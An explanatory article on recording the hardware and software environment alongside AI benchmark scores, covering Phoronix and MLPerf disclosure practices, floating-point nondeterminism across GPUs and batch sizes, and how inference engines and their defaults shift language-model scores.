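# Recording the hardware and software environment with AI evaluation scores

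## What it means to record the environment with a score

An environment record is a machine-readable description of the hardware, software and settings that produced a benchmark score, stored with that score. People who benchmark computer hardware have kept such records for many years. The benchmarking program automatically collects much of the information from the machine it runs on and attaches it to the result. Anyone who later doubts the result, or wants to know whether it applies to their own computer, can check the record.

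Scores for AI models also come from particular machines. When a model scores 63.6% on a test, a certain type of graphics processor (GPU) has done the arithmetic using a certain driver, and a program has loaded the model's weights and turned its output into text. How far the practice of recording the environment with hardware benchmark results applies to AI scores depends on what the score is for and who controls the machines.

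### How the Phoronix Test Suite reads a machine

The Phoronix Test Suite is an open-source program for running benchmarks on Linux, Windows, macOS and several other operating systems. Its developer, Phoronix Media, released version 1.0 in 2008, and according to the manual it now has more than 650 tests. When a user types one command with the name of a test, the program installs the test, runs it and reports the result. It also automatically collects detailed hardware and software information, the relevant system logs, and attributes such as compiler flags.

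The Phoronix Test Suite reads the system's details through a library called Phodevi, short for Phoronix Device Interface. According to the project's website, Phodevi reports the major hardware components, the graphics processor's clock information and the installed driver versions, among other things. An optional module logs sensor readings, such as processor temperature, while a test runs. The suite can also archive the system logs with the test and installation logs, which helps with problems that a list of components would not show, such as an unrelated event on the machine during a run. If the results of repeated runs vary by more than a set threshold, the suite can run the test again.

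Environment records became much more useful once people could search each other's. Michael Larabel and Matthew Tippett of Phoronix launched a public database, OpenBenchmarking.org, at a Linux conference in February 2011. Willis (2011) described it in *SCALE*, written for the Linux news site LWN. Users could upload their results, which were listed with the Linux distribution and version, the exact kernel, the video driver and the display server options. Each component listed was a link. Clicking on a hard disk brought up all the tests in the database from machines with that disk, even tests unrelated to disks. Another link ran the same test on the visitor's own computer. Given the ID of a published result, the current program runs the same tests from the command line and shows the new numbers beside the old ones.

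So a person who uploaded a graphics test also, without meaning to, provided data for someone else's question about kernels. That only works if the system description is complete and consistent, and Willis noticed where it was neither. Uploaders named their own systems, so someone comparing two graphics cards would sensibly name the systems after the cards, and a visitor looking up a processor test would then find a chart with bars labeled by graphics card. This typed field caused the confusion, while the harvested fields were reliable. Searching was also awkward, because clicking on a kernel on a processor's page opened the kernel's own page instead of narrowing the results to that kernel.

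At the launch, using pooled data to find driver regressions, meaning new driver versions that make things slower, was still only an idea. Larabel and Tippett suggested that the data might one day reveal a bug that a driver's testing had missed, or a distribution that had been getting gradually slower. The suite has tools for a narrower version of this job. One runs tests on a schedule or after each change to a program's code. Another takes a test that shows a slowdown and bisects the code's history. It tries a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, discards the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeats until it reaches the change responsible. The project reports having found regressions in the Linux kernel this way. Someone using bisection keeps the rest of the machine the same and changes one thing. Pooled uploads come from different people's computers, which usually differ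 in many ways, so even a perfect record of two machines will not show which difference affected the result.

### What MLPerf and SPEC ask testers to disclose

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure the speed of machine-learning systems, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Each submission includes a file describing the system, and the MLPerf submission rules list the file's fields and mark those that need a "meaningful response". In the 2024 rules, these include the processor model, the memory capacity, the type of cooling, and the number, model, memory and connections of the accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). Clock frequencies and cache sizes may be left blank. The three required software fields are the framework, the operating system, and everything else. A sample entry for "everything else" gives the exact versions of CUDA (NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs),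 two numerical libraries and a compiler.

MLPerf has no separate field for the GPU driver, the kernel or firmware. Submitters can mention them in the free-text fields, whereas the Phoronix suite records the driver and kernel by default. In other respects, MLPerf requires more detail. A second file records which weights the submitter started from, how they transformed them, what number format they used, and whether they retrained the model. Submitters must also identify any software component needed to reproduce the result, by a commit hash for public code, a name and version for an available program, or a checksum for a private one.

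The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an older benchmarking body, relies more on the tester's own account. The result format for SPECaccel, its accelerator benchmark, includes a notes section where the tester records compiler flags, system settings and other items that have no field of their own.

The MLPerf rules specify what the system description must contain and leave the submitter to fill it in, so which details a program collects and which a person types depend on the tools. MLCommons' *Submission Generation* describes a workflow in which one automated step fills in the system details, while the person supplies the submitter's name, a readable system name and any extra hardware notes. An older script, documented in MLCommons' *get-mlperf-inference-sut-description*, takes only the name and the submitter as its own options. Intel tells users of its prebuilt software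 packages to edit the submitter, system name and hardware notes by hand. MosaicML, whose training library could generate the description automatically, promised only a "best effort" at the fields and advised users to check them before submitting.

This division of labour is sensible because a program can get a GPU's model name from the driver but can't easily determine who is running the test or whether the rack is liquid-cooled. Mistakes are also hardest to catch in the fields that people fill in by hand. MLCommons' *Submission Rules*, a checklist from the 2024 rounds, warns reviewers that the automatic submission checker "only checks for the existence of the fields" and asks them to make sure that the contents are meaningful.

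That warning still mostly holds. *Submission checker modularization* (pgmpablo157321, 2025), which MLCommons merged in January 2026, reorganised the checker. According to the accompanying list of checks, the program confirms that the system file exists, that it contains the required fields, and that four administrative entries (availability, system type, submitter and division) have acceptable values. The list also mentions network fields but doesn't say which ones. For the processor, the accelerator and the software versions, the only listed check is that the entry is present. The newer checker that MLCommons provides for MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark of models served through an API, also requires the description to fit a formal schema, which can catch missing or malformed entries. None of its published rules compares the description with the actual machine, so a submitter who entered the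 wrong GPU in the right format would pass.

MLPerf relies mainly on people to catch errors in the recorded environment. Every submitter must review at least one other submission, and competitors have good reason to look closely. An evaluator who tests AI models alone has no competitors checking the record, so they benefit more from having a program record the hardware and software automatically.

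### When the environment is the thing being measured

A more fundamental difference between the two kinds of benchmark is what they measure. MLPerf's inference rules define a "system under test" as a set of hardware and software resources to be measured for performance, so the environment is itself the thing being tested. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that the organisers fix a task and a reference model, and submitters may optimise nearly everything else. Each system must meet a minimum accuracy. On the heavier of the two image-classification tasks, this was 99% of the accuracy that the reference model achieves with ordinary 32-bit numbers, or about 75.7% of images classified correctly. Systems that meet the minimum are compared only on speed, so the score is meant to change when someone swaps the GPU.

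A capability score is not supposed to depend on the environment. A person who reads that a model solves 63.6% of a set of science questions takes this as a fact about the model and expects it to hold on someone else's GPUs next month. If the score changes with the machine, something has gone wrong, or the score at least needs a qualification that was left out. The environment record therefore helps explain why two scores for the same model differ, or helps rule out some explanations, rather than describing the thing being measured.

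The software environment could already affect accuracy in the early days of MLPerf. Reddi and colleagues describe converting an object-detection model from TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, to TensorFlow Lite, its version for mobile devices. TensorFlow Lite lacked an operation the model used to merge overlapping boxes around an object, and substituted a faster one. Although the trained model stayed the same, its accuracy on the standard measure fell from 23.1% to 22.3%.

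For language models, the differences can be far larger. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers six models with publicly available weights. The company, which compares AI models and the services that run them, ran three tests on each model using machines it owned or rented, to get a reference result. It then ran the same tests on 103 public endpoints, the network addresses where providers offer these models, and expressed each endpoint's result as a percentage of the reference. For 24 endpoints, the whole 95% confidence interval was below the reference. If every endpoint had matched the reference, chance alone would have produced about two or three such results.

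In one of the worst cases, a provider of the model GLM-5.3 cut off every answer at 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The model often needs more than that to reason through a hard science question, so it scored 7.6% on those questions, against 63.6% for the reference. Other providers garbled the requests that a model makes to outside tools. Two endpoints for Muse Spark Open returned values such as booking IDs as numbers where the tool expected text, and lost eight or nine points on the tool-calling test. But all three endpoints that served GLM-5.3 Flash in a more compressed 4-bit format scored about as well as the 8-bit reference.

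An old-style hardware record would have missed much of this, because it would have listed the GPU and perhaps the driver, while the problem was in an output limit or in the code that formats tool calls. The index does not rule out hardware as a cause, though, because it compares complete services and cannot separate the effect of a GPU or a numerical library from the effects of everything above it.

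### How a model produces an answer

The environment can affect a score during the steps that turn a question into an answer. Given the tokens so far, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next. The program running the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and has the model compute again. A long answer may take tens of thousands of these steps.

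To pick a token, the program first turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that only three tokens are in play, with logits of 3.0, 2.9 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 51%, 46% and 3%. At temperature 0.5 they become 55%, 45% and 0.1%, so a lower temperature shifts the odds towards the leaders. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logprob, which some services return with the answer.

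The program then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Computers produce such randomness from a starting number, the seed. With the same seed, the same probabilities and the same drawing procedure, the program makes the same choices again. Alternatively, it can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Users ask for this by setting the temperature to 0. (The formula breaks down at zero, so programs treat the value as a special case.)

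Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but it gives the same answer every time only if the logits are the same every time. In the example, the top two tokens are 0.1 apart. When a gap is small enough, rounding differences between machines can reverse the order, and the model then continues a different text from that token on. A seed has the same limitation because it fixes the random draws but not the logits.

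### The layers of a serving stack

The serving stack is everything between a request and its answer. The table lists its layers from the bottom up, with the details that would identify each one in an environment record.

| Layer | What it does | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and its firmware | Does the arithmetic; the firmware is the built-in software that controls the chip | GPU model, number of GPUs, firmware version |
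| Kernel and GPU driver | Hand work from programs to the GPU | Version of each |
| Numerical and communication libraries | Multiply matrices; pass data between GPUs | Versions of CUDA and its libraries |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Turns the model's definition into library calls | Version and build |
| Inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp | Loads the weights, groups requests into batches, generates tokens | Version or commit, launch options |
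| Weights | Hold what the model has learned | Checksum of the files, number format |
| Generation settings | Control temperature, seed and maximum answer length | The values the engine actually applied |
| Output parsers | Separate reasoning, answer and tool calls | Parser name and version |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Cut text into tokens; lay out a conversation as one string, with markers for who is speaking | Checksum of the files |

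The chat template is easy to forget. It converts the user's list of messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model takes in, so two servers with identical weights but different templates can give the model different text to continue. When the model runs behind a commercial service, a routing layer also chooses which machine handles each request.

MLPerf's system description has fields for much of the lower part of this table, and its companion file covers the weights. Readers must look in the submitted code for details of the upper layers. That suits a speed benchmark, because the lower layers strongly affect speed. But the faults that Artificial Analysis traced were mostly in the generation settings, the parsers and the limits on request length. An environment record for capability scores therefore needs to describe the upper layers in as much detail as the lower ones.

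Some influences on a score, such as the evaluator's prompts and the grader, lie outside the serving stack. When Artificial Analysis corrected two answer keys in its long-document test and updated the language model that grades the answers, it warned that raw scores from before and after were not directly comparable, even though the models being tested had not changed.

### Three things "reproducible" can mean

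People who want a reproducible score may be after quite different things, and the demands on the environment differ accordingly.

The strictest aim is to reproduce the same tokens in response to every prompt. An engineer looking for a fault wants this because any difference in the output is then a sign that something has changed. It requires control over every layer of hardware and software that can alter a logit, and a single unrecorded library update may be enough to prevent this.

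A looser aim is to reproduce the score within error. Individual answers may differ as long as the total stays within the range that chance would produce. Someone who reruns the same questions needs to estimate that range from how much the score varies between runs, but it is easy to use the textbook standard error of a proportion, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, by mistake. That formula estimates how much the score might change with a different set of questions. Artificial Analysis gives GLM-5.3 Flash a reference score of 55.4% on its 250 science questions, for which the formula gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, or a 95% interval of about ±6. The variation between runs is much smaller. Artificial Analysis repeats this test ten times per endpoint and reports an average interval of ±1.6 points.

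The choice of interval can change the conclusion. Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints used about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference and scored 48.4% and 48.6%, about seven points lower. The textbook formula, applied to both scores, gives an interval of nearly ±9 points for the difference, so the gap could be luck. With the run-to-run figure, the interval is about ±2 points and the gap is clearly real. An evaluator who used the wider interval would conclude that the environment made no difference and stop investigating.

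The loosest aim is to reach the same conclusion from the score, such as which of two models is better or whether a model has passed a threshold that calls for extra safeguards. A shift of three points can reverse the ranking of two models that are two points apart, but not of two that are twenty points apart. The effect also depends on what the conclusion is about. The two faulty Muse Spark Open endpoints stayed within two points of the reference on science questions and long documents, so a conclusion about the model's scientific reasoning would have held, though one about its use of tools might not have.

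If two runs produce identical output and the grader is consistent, their scores will be identical and will support the same conclusion. But runs with different scores can also support the same conclusion, and different outputs can receive the same score. Most readers of a published score need only the conclusion, such as which model to buy, so they do not need a rerun to produce identical tokens. A stable ranking, however, does not prove that nothing in the stack has changed.

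### Three kinds of access

How much an evaluator can record depends on where the model runs. With a self-hosted model, the evaluator has the weights and controls the machines, so they can collect nearly every layer in the table, much as Phoronix does. Artificial Analysis works this way for its references, running the official weights at the recommended precision with vLLM or SGLang on named types of NVIDIA hardware. It publishes the full serving setup with each result.

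A managed API is a provider's service that runs the model on machines the evaluator cannot inspect. The evaluator can save the request, the settings, the time and the response. The model name may be a snapshot, which is meant to stay fixed, or an alias, which the provider can point to a newer model. Some services also return a system fingerprint, a short code for the configuration that produced the response. The evaluator has to infer the rest of the environment from the model's behaviour. For example, Artificial Analysis used answers that broke off to identify output caps, and token counts to identify reduced reasoning. But it also found one endpoint that did worse than the reference on two of the three tests, with no cause visible from outside.

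A benchmark that works through an API can still publish a full description of the environment if the machines' operator cooperates. MLCommons (2026) says the system under test in MLPerf Endpoints "is simply a URL", but each result links to descriptions of the hardware and software in every node, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. AMD, Google, Intel, Krai and NVIDIA submitted to the demonstration round in March 2026, and by 16 November NVIDIA (2026) was advertising its results on version 1.0. Companies take part because they want to show off their systems. An outside evaluator of a commercial model has no comparable leverage over the provider.

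A router adds a further unknown because it passes each request to one of several providers, often according to price or availability, so a single evaluation may run on several serving stacks. Artificial Analysis covered 26 endpoints for GLM-5.3 alone, and they preserved from 67% to 99% of the reference score. If an evaluator sends a thousand questions through a router without logging which provider answered each one, the score is an average over an unknown mixture of such endpoints, and the next run may use a different mixture.

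## How hardware, precision and batch size change a model's answers

Two GPUs can run the same weights on the same prompt with greedy decoding and still produce different answers, usually because they add the same numbers in a different order. The sums then differ very slightly, and occasionally the difference is enough to change which token the model picks.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

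People commonly run language models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading 1, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, and the computer rounds the result of every addition to one of them. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the sum of three numbers can depend on which two the computer adds first.

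*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 then gives 1.0043, just past the midpoint between 1.0 and 1.0078, so it rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.0, so both small numbers are lost. In FP32, where the spacing near 1.0 is about 0.0000001, both orders give the same result. But with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the two orders differ in the last digits even in FP32.

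GPUs usually lose less precision than this example suggests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how they keep the running total of a matrix multiplication in FP32 and round it to BF16 only when they write it to memory. Adding the same numbers in a different order then changes the total by perhaps a few parts in a million, and both totals usually round to the same BF16 number. Occasionally the totals fall on either side of the midpoint between two BF16 numbers, so the stored values differ by a whole BF16 step and the next layer of the model starts from different inputs.

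These differences change the logits and can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. Yuan and colleagues show two answers to the same question that were identical up to a certain word. In one run, the probability of "know" as the next word was 49.75% and that of "have" was 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. After such a split, a reasoning model may work through the problem differently and reach a different final answer.

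How often rounding changes a model's output depends on how often its top two tokens are nearly tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions in the output of three models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, far too large for rounding to matter. But about 1% of the gaps were below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. Running the model in BF16 on a different type of GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063.

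Where BF16 answers first diverged, the median gap was 0.125, and the probabilities in the "know" and "have" example imply the same gap in the first run. Neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32 are also 0.125 apart, so one rounding step in a logit in that range can close the gap.

A small risk at each token adds up over a long answer. If each token has a probability p of flipping, an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere with probability

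1 − (1 − p)^L

Cooper and colleagues' figures imply that p, the chance of diverging at each token, is roughly 0.3% for BF16. At that rate, a 200-token answer has about a 45% chance of diverging, and a 2,000-token answer is almost certain to. The formula treats tokens as independent, and its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates. For small gaps, the share of tokens at risk is roughly proportional to the size of the numerical shift. Ten times more precision therefore gives about a tenth as many flips, but only exact agreement rules them out.

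Random sampling does not avoid the problem. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models 50 times in each of several set-ups on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely changed. This follows from the formula that turns logits into probabilities. At temperature 1, a small change δ in one token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ for a token at 50% but only 0.01δ for one at 99%. A model that gives one token a probability near 1 at nearly every step is therefore less affected than one that often splits the probability among several tokens, even if the hardware changes the logits of both equally.

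### Why the order of addition changes

A matrix multiplication produces each output number by adding up thousands of products, 4,096 of them in one layer that Cooper and colleagues tested. Adding these one after another takes 4,095 steps. If the GPU adds many pairs at the same time, then adds pairs of those sums, and so on, it needs only 12 rounds. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that the number of additions is the same either way, so the GPU gains its speed by dividing up the sum.

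The division depends on the GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the GPU. On NVIDIA hardware, software often lets cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, choose the kernel. The choice depends partly on the shape of the matrices and the type of GPU, and NVIDIA may change the selection rules between versions.

**GPU type.** Cooper and colleagues ran the same seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using bit-identical inputs and cuBLAS in FP32. The A100 and L40S outputs differed on all seven, the H100 and L40S outputs on five, and the A100 and H100 outputs on four. Where two GPUs' outputs differed, 88–99% of the numbers were different, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

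Even the same kernel may give different results on different GPUs, because their tensor cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic, can round differently. NVIDIA does not document how they round, but Cankaya reproduced the behaviour of several GPUs in software, drawing on other researchers' measurements. The A100's tensor core aligns eight products and the running total in a window 26 bits wide and cuts off any bits that do not fit. Other generations of tensor core do this differently. NVIDIA warns that its cuBLASDx library may not give bit-identical results for identical inputs on different GPU architectures.

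**Batch size.** A server usually processes several requests together, as rows of one matrix. Adding a request changes the matrix's shape, and cuBLAS may then select a different kernel for the whole batch. Cooper and colleagues tracked one row at twelve batch sizes between 1 and 64. With cuBLAS, the row differed from its single-request result at eleven of the twelve sizes, for every shape and GPU they tried. In Cankaya's experiments, results depended on the number of other requests but never on their text. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected results while the model was processing the prompt, but it still did while the model was generating the answer.

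**Number of GPUs.** Operators can split a large model across GPUs in two ways. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, so the GPUs must combine partial sums, and the number of slices can affect the order of addition. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds whole layers and passes its results on. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 with pipeline parallelism on one, two and four A100s and got identical outputs.

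**Autotuning** software times many versions of a kernel on the local machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on their three GPUs, it selected the same version on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on the A100 changed the selected version for one shape, because two versions were almost equally fast. Selecting a different version does not always change the result. Cooper and colleagues had restricted the search to kernels with standard arithmetic and a fixed order for combining partial sums, and the outputs still matched for 7 of the 9 shapes.

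Most of this variation is repeatable, though it may look random to an evaluator. Cankaya got bit-identical outputs from repeated runs as long as the GPU model, software, number format, division between GPUs and batch size stayed the same. The exception was a kernel for some compressed models in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. When Cooper and colleagues tested kernels that work this way, 50 runs gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 combinations of shape and GPU. Unless they use such a kernel, two runs that disagree must differ in something the evaluator could in principle have recorded.

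### How far the scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of what this does to benchmark scores. They tested two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two ordinary chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model on five tests of mathematics and programming with greedy decoding, using every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each of these 12 configurations in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

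The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two of the tests. AIME'24 has 30 problems from a high-school mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

| Test and number format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 in BF16 | 9.15 | 1.71 | 4.60 | 1.92 |
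| AIME'24 in FP16 | 5.74 | 0 | 6.00 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 in BF16 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 in FP16 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, 9.15 points, is a standard deviation of less than three problems, since each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points. The abstract's description of it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" understates the range. On the A100s alone, the model's score in BF16 ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%, or from 11 to 16 correct answers. In FP32 it solved 13 problems in all six A100 configurations. FP32 made the score stable but did not make the model better at mathematics, since the average BF16 score was slightly higher.

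Suppose someone compares two models like this one on AIME'24, running each once in BF16 on whatever GPUs are free. If each score has a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 13 points. A published lead of five points would then be very weak evidence of which model is better. On MATH500, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for the difference.

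The text changes far more than the scores do. In BF16, the Qwen reasoning model's answers to 99.6% of the MATH500 problems diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations, yet the standard deviation of its score was only about one point. On AIME'24 the answers first diverged after 46 tokens on average, and the length of the answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. This matters for anyone who reports how many tokens a model needs, as well as how often it is right. FP32 greatly reduced the divergence but did not always remove it. On the hardest programming test, 24% of this model's answers still diverged. (For MATH500 in FP32, the paper gives 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another.)

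A score can stay steady because many flips replace a word with a near-synonym, and because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this cancellation in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. On WinoGrande, a multiple-choice test of common sense, LLaDA's accuracy stayed at 73.5% when the GPU changed, but about 0.6% of the questions switched between right and wrong, which an evaluator comparing only totals would miss.

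The advantage of FP32 is much less certain with random sampling than with greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 samples per AIME'24 problem in six A100 configurations. The Qwen reasoning model's average score had a standard deviation across them of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 samples, BF16 varied less than FP32, at 0.4 points against 0.7. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems, which seems reasonable. For the shorter answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FP32 gave exactly the same average in all six configurations.

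In tests by Yuan and colleagues, neither the type nor the number of GPUs had a consistent effect on how much results varied. The probability of the top token varied slightly less on L40S GPUs than on A100s, but the Qwen reasoning model's AIME'24 score varied more on the L40S, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points compared with 5.4 on the A100. Using four GPUs instead of two tended to increase the variation in probabilities on the L40S and often reduced it on the A100.

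Two studies of batch size measured different kinds of variation and found opposite trends. Yuan and colleagues compared GPUs at a fixed batch size and found slightly less variation when that size was larger. Fu and colleagues kept the same GPU, changed the other prompts in the batch, and found more variation in larger batches. An environment record can therefore show that two scores came from different configurations, but not how many points to adjust either score by to make them comparable.

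More recently, Cooper and colleagues confirmed that the text diverges on other models and GPUs. They ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, using the same software environment on the A100, L40S and H100. In BF16, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of the problems in a test. The first difference came after 65 to 208 tokens on average.

Cooper and colleagues also found that changes in the prompt can look like hardware noise. The chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so when a set of runs continued past midnight, the model received different prompts on different days. This caused up to 37.6% of the answers to diverge when they otherwise would not have. They kept the date constant for their measurements. Evaluators should check that the prompts were identical, token by token, before attributing a difference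 to the GPU.

Both groups used small models, and Yuan and colleagues say that models above 70 billion parameters might behave differently. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in token probabilities across four Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone has little effect on this variation, at least in that range.

### What the driver contributes

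Hardware benchmarks such as the Phoronix Test Suite routinely record the GPU driver. There appears to be no published test that changes only the driver and compares a language model's outputs. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Cooper and colleagues state which driver they used.

The GPU driver could affect a model's answers. Developers often ship kernels as machine code for particular GPUs, but if they ship only an intermediate form, the driver translates it into machine code when the program loads. Yang and colleagues note that a driver update can then change the resulting bits even though the program has stayed the same.

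Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) take this risk seriously in *EigenAI*, which describes their company's service for letting outsiders check a model's output by running it again. They tell operators to fix the exact versions of both CUDA and the driver. With these precautions, separate machines with the same GPU model produced identical outputs every time, while an A100 and an H100 never matched. This shows that fixing the whole setup produces matching outputs, but not that a different driver would have prevented the match.

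The closest evidence comes from Cankaya, who compared versions of the CUDA toolkit, which includes cuBLAS and is separate from the driver. On A100s, versions 12.8 and 12.9 gave bit-identical results. Between 11.8 and 12.1, the numbers passed from layer to layer differed by 1–5%, which Cankaya attributes to changes in how cuBLAS selects kernels. Minor firmware differences had no effect. A100s rented from two companies also gave identical results when the toolkit and the other listed software matched. The list did not include the driver, so if the companies were running different drivers, this is mild evidence that the driver often makes no difference.

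A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* quotes the documentation of the time for cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library. In it, NVIDIA promised bit-identical results on every run with the same toolkit version, GPU architecture and number of processing units, but not across toolkit versions. The promise did not mention the driver. The quoted documentation is many versions old and covers only this one library.

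On this evidence, the toolkit is more likely than the driver to be the cause when two runs disagree, but nobody has ruled the driver out. Anyone who controls a machine could test this by running a fixed set of prompts one at a time, saving the logprobs, updating only the driver and running the prompts again. If the logprobs changed, and reinstalling the old driver restored the original values, that would confirm the driver was the cause. Until then, the driver version is worth recording because doing so takes almost no effort.

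### What the record needs to hold

Cankaya lists five facts needed to reproduce an output bit for bit on NVIDIA hardware: the GPU model, the exact weights in the number format used, how the model is divided across GPUs, the versions of the software and any custom kernels, and the batch size at each step. The driver version and any autotuned kernel choices are also worth recording. In Cankaya's tests, number format had the largest effect, followed by the software that computes attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another), and then the GPU model. Batch size and tensor parallelism had smaller effects.

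The record should give the GPU's full model name, because the generation is not specific enough. In Cankaya's comparison, the A100 and A40 gave different results even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, while the H100 and H200 matched exactly.

The second is the number format. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, software nominally using FP32 may round its inputs to a shorter format called TF32 for speed. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, this rounding made the error about 160 times larger. They had switched TF32 off in PyTorch, but kernels written in Triton, a separate programming language for GPUs, used it anyway unless each operation specified otherwise. Recording only "FP32" therefore doesn't show whether the software used TF32.

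Batch size is the hardest fact to record, and evaluators rarely log it. A configuration file may give a batch size of 32, but in a typical server this is only an upper limit. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave when they finish, so the batch size may change many times during a single long answer. Cankaya estimates that logging the actual batch size takes one whole number per step. If the server reads new prompts and writes answers in the same step, the log also needs each request's length and whether the server was reading its prompt or writing its answer.

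The batch size is difficult to work out after a run. When Cankaya replayed A100 outputs on an H100, the change of GPU already caused a mismatch, and using the wrong batch size made it only 3–8% larger. Evaluators therefore have to log the batch size during the run, unless they use kernels designed to give the same result at any batch size.

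## How the inference engine and its defaults change scores

The inference engine can change a score much more than the GPU does. Each engine has its own kernels, so switching engines causes the same kind of rounding differences as switching GPUs. But engines also choose defaults for settings the evaluator leaves unspecified, and some change the prompt before the model receives it.

### Five engines and a reference

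*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference engine, Hugging Face's general-purpose transformers library. Speed gives evaluators a strong reason to prefer a specialised engine. With the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, transformers generated about 12 tokens per second and SGLang about 137.

The researchers kept everything else the same, using one H100, FP16 weights and greedy decoding. They sent one request at a time and repeated each combination with twelve seeds. They applied each model's chat template themselves so that every engine would start from the same text. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four tests: GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming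 problems). The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

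The DeepSeek model had the largest gap, scoring 78.47% on GSM8K with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama, a difference of 219 problems. The three Qwen3 models' scores hardly changed on the same test.

A rough calculation shows which of these gaps could be due to chance. If switching engines flips one answer in ten between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, the difference between the two scores on a test of n questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/n), which is 2.2 points on GPQA and 0.9 on GSM8K. Random flips at that rate could easily spread six scores over several points on GPQA, but the 16.6-point gap on GSM8K is about 19 standard deviations, so something must have shifted the answers in one direction.

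Ollama gave 61.87% with all twelve seeds, so repeating the run would not have exposed the problem. An evaluator who saw identical results might well conclude that the score was reliable.

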